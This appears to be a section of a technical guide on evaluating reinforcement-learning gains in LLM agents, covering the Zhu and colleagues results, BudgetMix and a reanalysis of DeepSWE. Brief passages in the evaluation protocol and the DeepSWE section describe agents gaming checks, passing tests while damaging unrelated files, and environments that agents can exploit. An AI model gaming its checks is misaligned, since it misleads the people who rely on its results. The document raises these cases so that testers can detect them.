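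Zhai and colleagues tested what training had improved in a Qwen2.5-7B search agent. They trained it on 200 questions, then tested it on 100 in which the second search depends on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts per question, each with up to five searches, the GRPO agent solved 81 questions, the untrained model 77 and an SFT model 73. With one attempt, however, the untrained model solved 36.3% and the GRPO agent 33.5%.

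This is weak evidence that GRPO extended the agent's reach. The GRPO agent gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. On 100 maths problems, which the training data didn't cover, SFT raised the number solved from 84 to 89, so a shift of this size can occur without relevant training. The comparison with SFT is clearer, since GRPO did better on nine questions and SFT on one, but GRPO trained for about 55 hours and SFT for 12 minutes.

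Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO on four benchmarks. The benchmarks are BFCL; the FrozenLake grid game without random moves; DeepCoder-MT, in which the agent writes a program, sees which unit tests pass and revises it; and InterCode-SQL, which tests database queries.

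The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as $K$ rose to 128. This held for PPO and GiGPO. It also held on terminal tasks, for which the training data came from *Tmax* (2026).

Agents may therefore differ from models that give single answers, but the two studies also used different models and training data. Training one model on single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same programming problems would be a cleaner test.

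The limit on single answers isn't absolute either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher success with both one attempt and 256 when training included a teacher's guidance on problems near the base model's limit. The teacher supplied the new reasoning, so this is compatible with Yue and colleagues' result. Pretraining also matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares two models that received the same initial fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning was more stable and reached a higher level in the model whose pretraining had included agentic data.

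### Better after a mistake, but not at every step

Zhu and colleagues next fixed $K$ at 8 and lowered the limit on turns. The full limits were 70 turns for FrozenLake, 24 for BFCL and 10 for the other two. The table gives success rates in per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. BudgetMix is their version of training with varying turn limits.

| Benchmark | Base, quarter of turns | GRPO, quarter | BudgetMix, quarter | Base, all turns | GRPO, all | BudgetMix, all |
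|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

The GRPO model beat the base model on every benchmark with the full turn limit, but on none with a quarter of it. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns. An agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT problem in one turn, yet under the reduced limit the 8-billion-parameter GRPO model scored 31.5% on that benchmark, compared with 42.8% for its base model.

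Zhu and colleagues gave the base and GRPO versions of Qwen3-4B the same intermediate states, half taken from the base model's attempts and half from the GRPO model's. They sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared their average quality. On FrozenLake, an action's quality was its exact value assuming perfect play afterwards. On DeepCoder-MT, it was the share of unit tests that the next program passed.

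| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the GRPO model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| GRPO model's final success from error states | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Base model's final success from error states | 22.9% | 38.6% |

The GRPO model was therefore better than the base model at recovering from errors, but its actions were no better on average and may have been slightly worse. A share below 50% doesn't prove a decline, because some states may have been ties.

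The errors in this test were artificial. On FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that took the agent farther from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT a smaller model damaged the program. A test on BFCL used 191 errors that the two models had made themselves. The GRPO model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while average action quality fell by 0.097. A terminal reward allows this because it is the same whether an attempt succeeds directly or after several corrections. The size of the fall may not accurately reflect the GRPO model's own attempts, since Zhu and colleagues measured it on 512 states from the base model's attempts, and the GRPO model may rarely reach those states. A useful rewrite that temporarily breaks the program can also get a lower unit-test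 score.

Being able to recover from errors helps the refund agent after a failed lookup, but not after it has sent money to the wrong customer. Zhu and colleagues point to the same risk in financial and database operations.

### Likely actions, unlikely attempts

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the GRPO model was taking actions that its base model would hardly ever take. On terminal tasks, the base model's average negative log-probability was 12.20 for the GRPO model's actions and 10.25 for its own. The difference of 1.95 makes a typical GRPO action about a seventh as probable under the base model as one of its own. (The text describes these figures as per token, but they make more sense as totals for whole actions, which is what the formula computes.)

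Small differences add up over an attempt. Over 20 such actions, the probabilities differ by a factor of about $10^{17}$. For whole attempts, the researchers summed the difference in log-probability over every response $r_i$, including its reasoning:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(\tau) = \sum_i \left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(r_i \mid h_i) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(r_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

The sum was about 228 for successful GRPO attempts and 26 for successful base attempts. Length doesn't explain the gap, since pairs of similar length still differed by 185.9 on terminal tasks and 805.8 on BFCL.

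This is consistent with the idea that training makes the model better at combining plausible actions into a successful attempt, but doesn't establish it. The average of this sum over all attempts from the trained policy is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. A large value means that the policy has changed, but some of the change could be in how the model phrases its reasoning. The base model might also solve the task through a different sequence that it is much more likely to produce.

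### Training with different turn limits

BudgetMix keeps the reward and changes only the turn limit. For each task, the trainer picks a limit at random:

$$T(x) \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\left\{\left\lceil \tfrac{k}{10}\,T_{\max}(x)\right\rceil : k = 1,\ldots,10\right\}$$

If the refund agent's full limit is 20 turns, each GRPO group might get a limit of 2, 4 or any other even number up to 20, shared by all its attempts. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns remaining, and an attempt that doesn't finish within its limit earns zero reward. Short limits leave less room for corrections, so early decisions matter more.

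Compared with training at the full turn limit, BudgetMix raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. These averages cover GRPO, GiGPO and PPO. With all turns available, the average gain on each benchmark was only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Action quality stayed level or rose slightly during training.

The ordinary agents had trained only at the full turn limit, so some of their deficit at a quarter of that limit may reflect a lack of practice at pacing themselves. Either way, BudgetMix is useful if the deployed agent will face varying limits.

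Accurate process rewards, where they exist, are an alternative. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value kept the trained agent's performance steadier across limits. BFCL has no such values, and GiGPO and PPO gave results there similar to GRPO's under tight limits.

Zhu and colleagues tested small models, mostly on artificial tasks, and report neither an SFT baseline nor repeated training runs. Gains of about one point at the full turn limit could easily be due to chance. The improvement at a quarter of that limit is more convincing because it appeared in all 24 comparisons of model size, algorithm and benchmark.

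### A protocol for judging a reported gain

1. Compare the agent with an SFT baseline that used equal compute. One fair version lets the starting model make many attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains on those.
2. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and test each resulting model several times.
3. Test in an environment that training did not use. STAR's 7B travel planner got worse at outside questions, and an agent trained in simulation also needs a test on real tools.
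4. Fix both the turn and token limits, and report results at more than one turn limit. With a turn limit alone, an agent can gain by writing far more in each turn.
5. Run the models before and after training in the same harness, and preferably also in one that neither has trained with.
6. Count side effects, such as duplicate refunds and changes to other customers' orders.
7. Read a sample of successful attempts to see whether the agent did the task or gamed the check.

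Repeated tests matter because agents vary a great deal from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many benchmarks report one run without confidence intervals. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, detecting a true gain of $\Delta$ with 80% probability takes about

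$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per agent, at the usual 5% significance level. With their median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, that is nine runs for a two-point gain and 36 for a one-point gain. These runs measure one finished model more precisely. They don't replace additional training seeds, or additional tasks.

The harness can matter even more. Devstral-2, a coding model, solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness called nano-agent and 34.9% in another, R2E-Gym.

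Detecting rare side effects takes many attempts. If 100 refund attempts contain no wrongful refund, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. When reading attempts, the tester should begin with tasks that only the trained model solved, because it may have gamed the check on those tasks rather than gained a new ability. Checks that can be gamed are common enough that one dataset cited in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) contains 331 terminal environments that agents can exploit.

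### The protocol applied to DeepSWE

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) presents a coding agent trained from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone. The agent's reported score on SWE-bench Verified is 42.2% with one attempt and 71.0% with 16. A headline figure of 59% was obtained with extra computation at test time, so it isn't comparable with the one-attempt score. The model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, reports an increase of about 20% from 200 training steps.

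Bjarnason and colleagues independently tested both models, with ten runs per setting. DeepSWE was trained in the R2E-Gym harness but not in nano-agent. Temperature controls how randomly a model samples tokens, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely token.

| Setting | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym, recommended temperatures | 23.9 | 34.4 | +10.5 |
| R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | 22.3 | 19.2 | −3.1 |
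| nano-agent, temperature 0 | 16.4 | 20.4 | +4.0 |

At the recommended temperatures, the gain is much too large to be run-to-run noise, but it is only about half the "20%" in the model card, if that figure means percentage points. At temperature 0, DeepSWE did worse than its starting model in the harness used to train it. The recommended temperatures are the fairer test because reinforcement learning improves sampled behaviour, but a user who changed that setting could lose the whole benefit.

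The best of the ten runs at the recommended temperature reached 37.0%, 5.2 points below the published 42.2%. A different token or turn limit could explain the gap. The project's instructions, rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, set a context of 65,536 tokens, and a tighter limit would cut off long attempts.

The closest SFT comparison is Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, which fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding attempts and raised its score from 36.4% to 59.4%. That 23.0-point gain is more than twice the gain in the DeepSWE rerun, but the two differed in compute and test set-up. The untrained model scored 23.9% in the rerun, 12.5 points lower than in CoderForge-Preview, and that difference is larger than the gain from reinforcement learning in the rerun.

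DeepSWE is also a single trained model, so ten test runs can't show how much the result would change with another training seed. All these scores come from coding tasks, where an agent can pass the tests even if it damaged unrelated files or exploited a weak check. A tester would have to inspect the attempts to find out whether it did.

Without the same figure for Qwen3-32B, we can't tell from the 71.0% for 16 attempts whether training enabled the model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before. Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs would allow a comparison at up to ten attempts. For DeepSWE, they report 52.9% for at least one success in five attempts and 15.5% for success in all five.
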